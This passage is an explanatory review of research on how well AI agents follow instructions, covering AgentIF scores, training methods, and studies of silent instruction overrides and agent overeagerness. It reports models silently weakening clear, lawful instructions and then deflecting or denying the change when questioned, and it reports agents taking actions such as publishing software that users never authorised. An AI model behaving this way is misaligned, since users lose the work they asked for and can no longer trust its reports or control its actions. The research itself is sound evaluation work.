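To find out why models failed conditional constraints, Qi and colleagues took the ones that four models had missed and removed the conditions, so that the requirements always applied. If a model then succeeded, they concluded that it had misjudged the condition. Misjudged conditions explained over 30% of the failures. In the rest, the model still didn't meet the requirement. Most tool errors came from using a forbidden tool or leaving out a required one, and reasoning models left out required tools more often.

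o1-mini met 59.8% of AgentIF's constraints, and it met every constraint in 26.9% of instructions. If failures were independent, the second figure would be only about 0.2% (0.598^11.9, with an average of 11.9 constraints per instruction). Some of the gap arises because conditional constraints that don't apply aren't counted, and because instructions with many constraints count for more in the constraint-level rate. Failures probably also cluster by agent, since each system prompt appears in about 14 instructions and one rule that a model can't follow may make it fail all 14. This repetition also means that AgentIF's 707 instructions sample 50 applications rather than 707 separate situations.

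In AgentIF, almost no model perfectly followed an instruction of more than 6,000 words. Length may not be the only cause, since the longest instructions probably come from a few agents and also have more constraints. AgentIF can't separate these effects as a controlled experiment could, because its instructions vary in length, source and number of constraints all at once.

The tool scores give some reason to doubt the checks. Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.5%, and the much stronger o1-mini scored 43.2%. All the models may share a weakness, but faulty checks, or rules that no written response could satisfy, would produce the same pattern. Qi and colleagues reviewed the checks by hand but don't report how often the final verdicts match human judgments.

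### AgentIF in 2026

Newer models do only modestly better. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 met 66.1% of AgentIF's constraints, 6.3 points more than o1-mini in 2025. It gives no task-level pass rate, so it doesn't show whether a current model follows more than 27% of the instructions perfectly.

Small models can score close to large ones here. *SEIF* is a training method in which one copy of a model writes increasingly hard instructions while another copy learns to follow them. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 54.2% to 60.5%, above GPT-4o's 58.5%. On IFEval, the trained model scored 78.6%, 6 points below GPT-4o.

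Scores have risen much faster on IFBench than on AgentIF. Progress on AgentIF may be slower because long system prompts are harder to follow, or because developers train less on this kind of instruction. Errors in its checks could also hold down every model's score.

### Models that silently change an instruction

Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) had 13 models answer questions from company documents under custom instructions, and report in *The Instruction Gap* that compliance varied widely between models.

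Models can also depart from instructions they are able to follow. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear, lawful work instructions from 12 business areas, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing an HR policy. A model could suggest changes as long as it kept them separate from the draft. AlShikh counted a silent override when a model weakened or altered the instruction without flagging the change.

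Suppose the manager of our building wants the water notice to say that residents must keep their taps closed during the repairs. A model that writes "we recommend keeping your taps closed" has turned a requirement into a recommendation, even if the notice has the right length, format, hours and tone.

Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode 42.8% of the instructions and Claude Fable 5.2 overrode 29.7%. The next highest rates were 13.8% for Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, so the tasks themselves were within reach of most models. The difference was largest in these areas:

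| Area | Two Claude models | Other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8% | 19.9% |
| Human resources | 66.7% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4% | 5.9% |
| Finance and wealth management | 65.4% | 6.5% |

The Claude figures are rough because each area has about 12 prompts. The legal figure, for example, is based on 17 of 24 responses. The overall rates for the two models are also slightly too low because they count missing results as no override. Excluding missing results, the rates are 46.3% for Opus 5.5 and 35.8% for Fable 5.2.

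The gap between the Claude models and the rest is too large to be due to chance, but the exact rates depend on judgement. Two lawyers might disagree about whether a work order was clear and whether a reworded clause is weaker than the one requested.

AlShikh also challenged the Claude models about 65 of the overrides over four turns. The model admitted substituting its own judgement in 75.4% of these cases, and deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats in 20.0%. The admissions are weak evidence of why the changes happened, since a model under repeated questioning may just agree with the user.

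A checklist item requiring the exact term would catch such a change, but a judge scoring by preference might rate the response higher if the milder wording seemed more responsible.

### Requirements that users leave out

Extracting constraints from a request captures only the ones the user wrote. The building manager wouldn't think to add that the notice mustn't include a made-up phone number for the plumber. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests agents on such unstated requirements. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all of them in 48.3% of scenarios. The best open model, a version of DeepSeek-V3, did so in 27.3%. Open models also often went ahead with dangerous operations that leading commercial models refused. Extended reasoning added about 1.5 points for two models and didn't help the others, although it had helped every model *ComplexIF* tested this way.

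Agents can also go too far in guessing what a user wants. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) looks for actions that the user never authorised. In one example, the user asks a question, and the agent explains how to release a new version of some software and also publishes it. Under the audit's rules, silence, an enthusiastic question and the agent's own reading that the user "clearly wanted" the change do not count as permission.

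These two tests are compatible if unstated requirements only limit how an agent does a job it already has, and any new job needs permission. This distinction is harder to draw in written work. If a model adds a protective clause the client never mentioned, one grader could count it as a silent override and another as attention to an unstated need.
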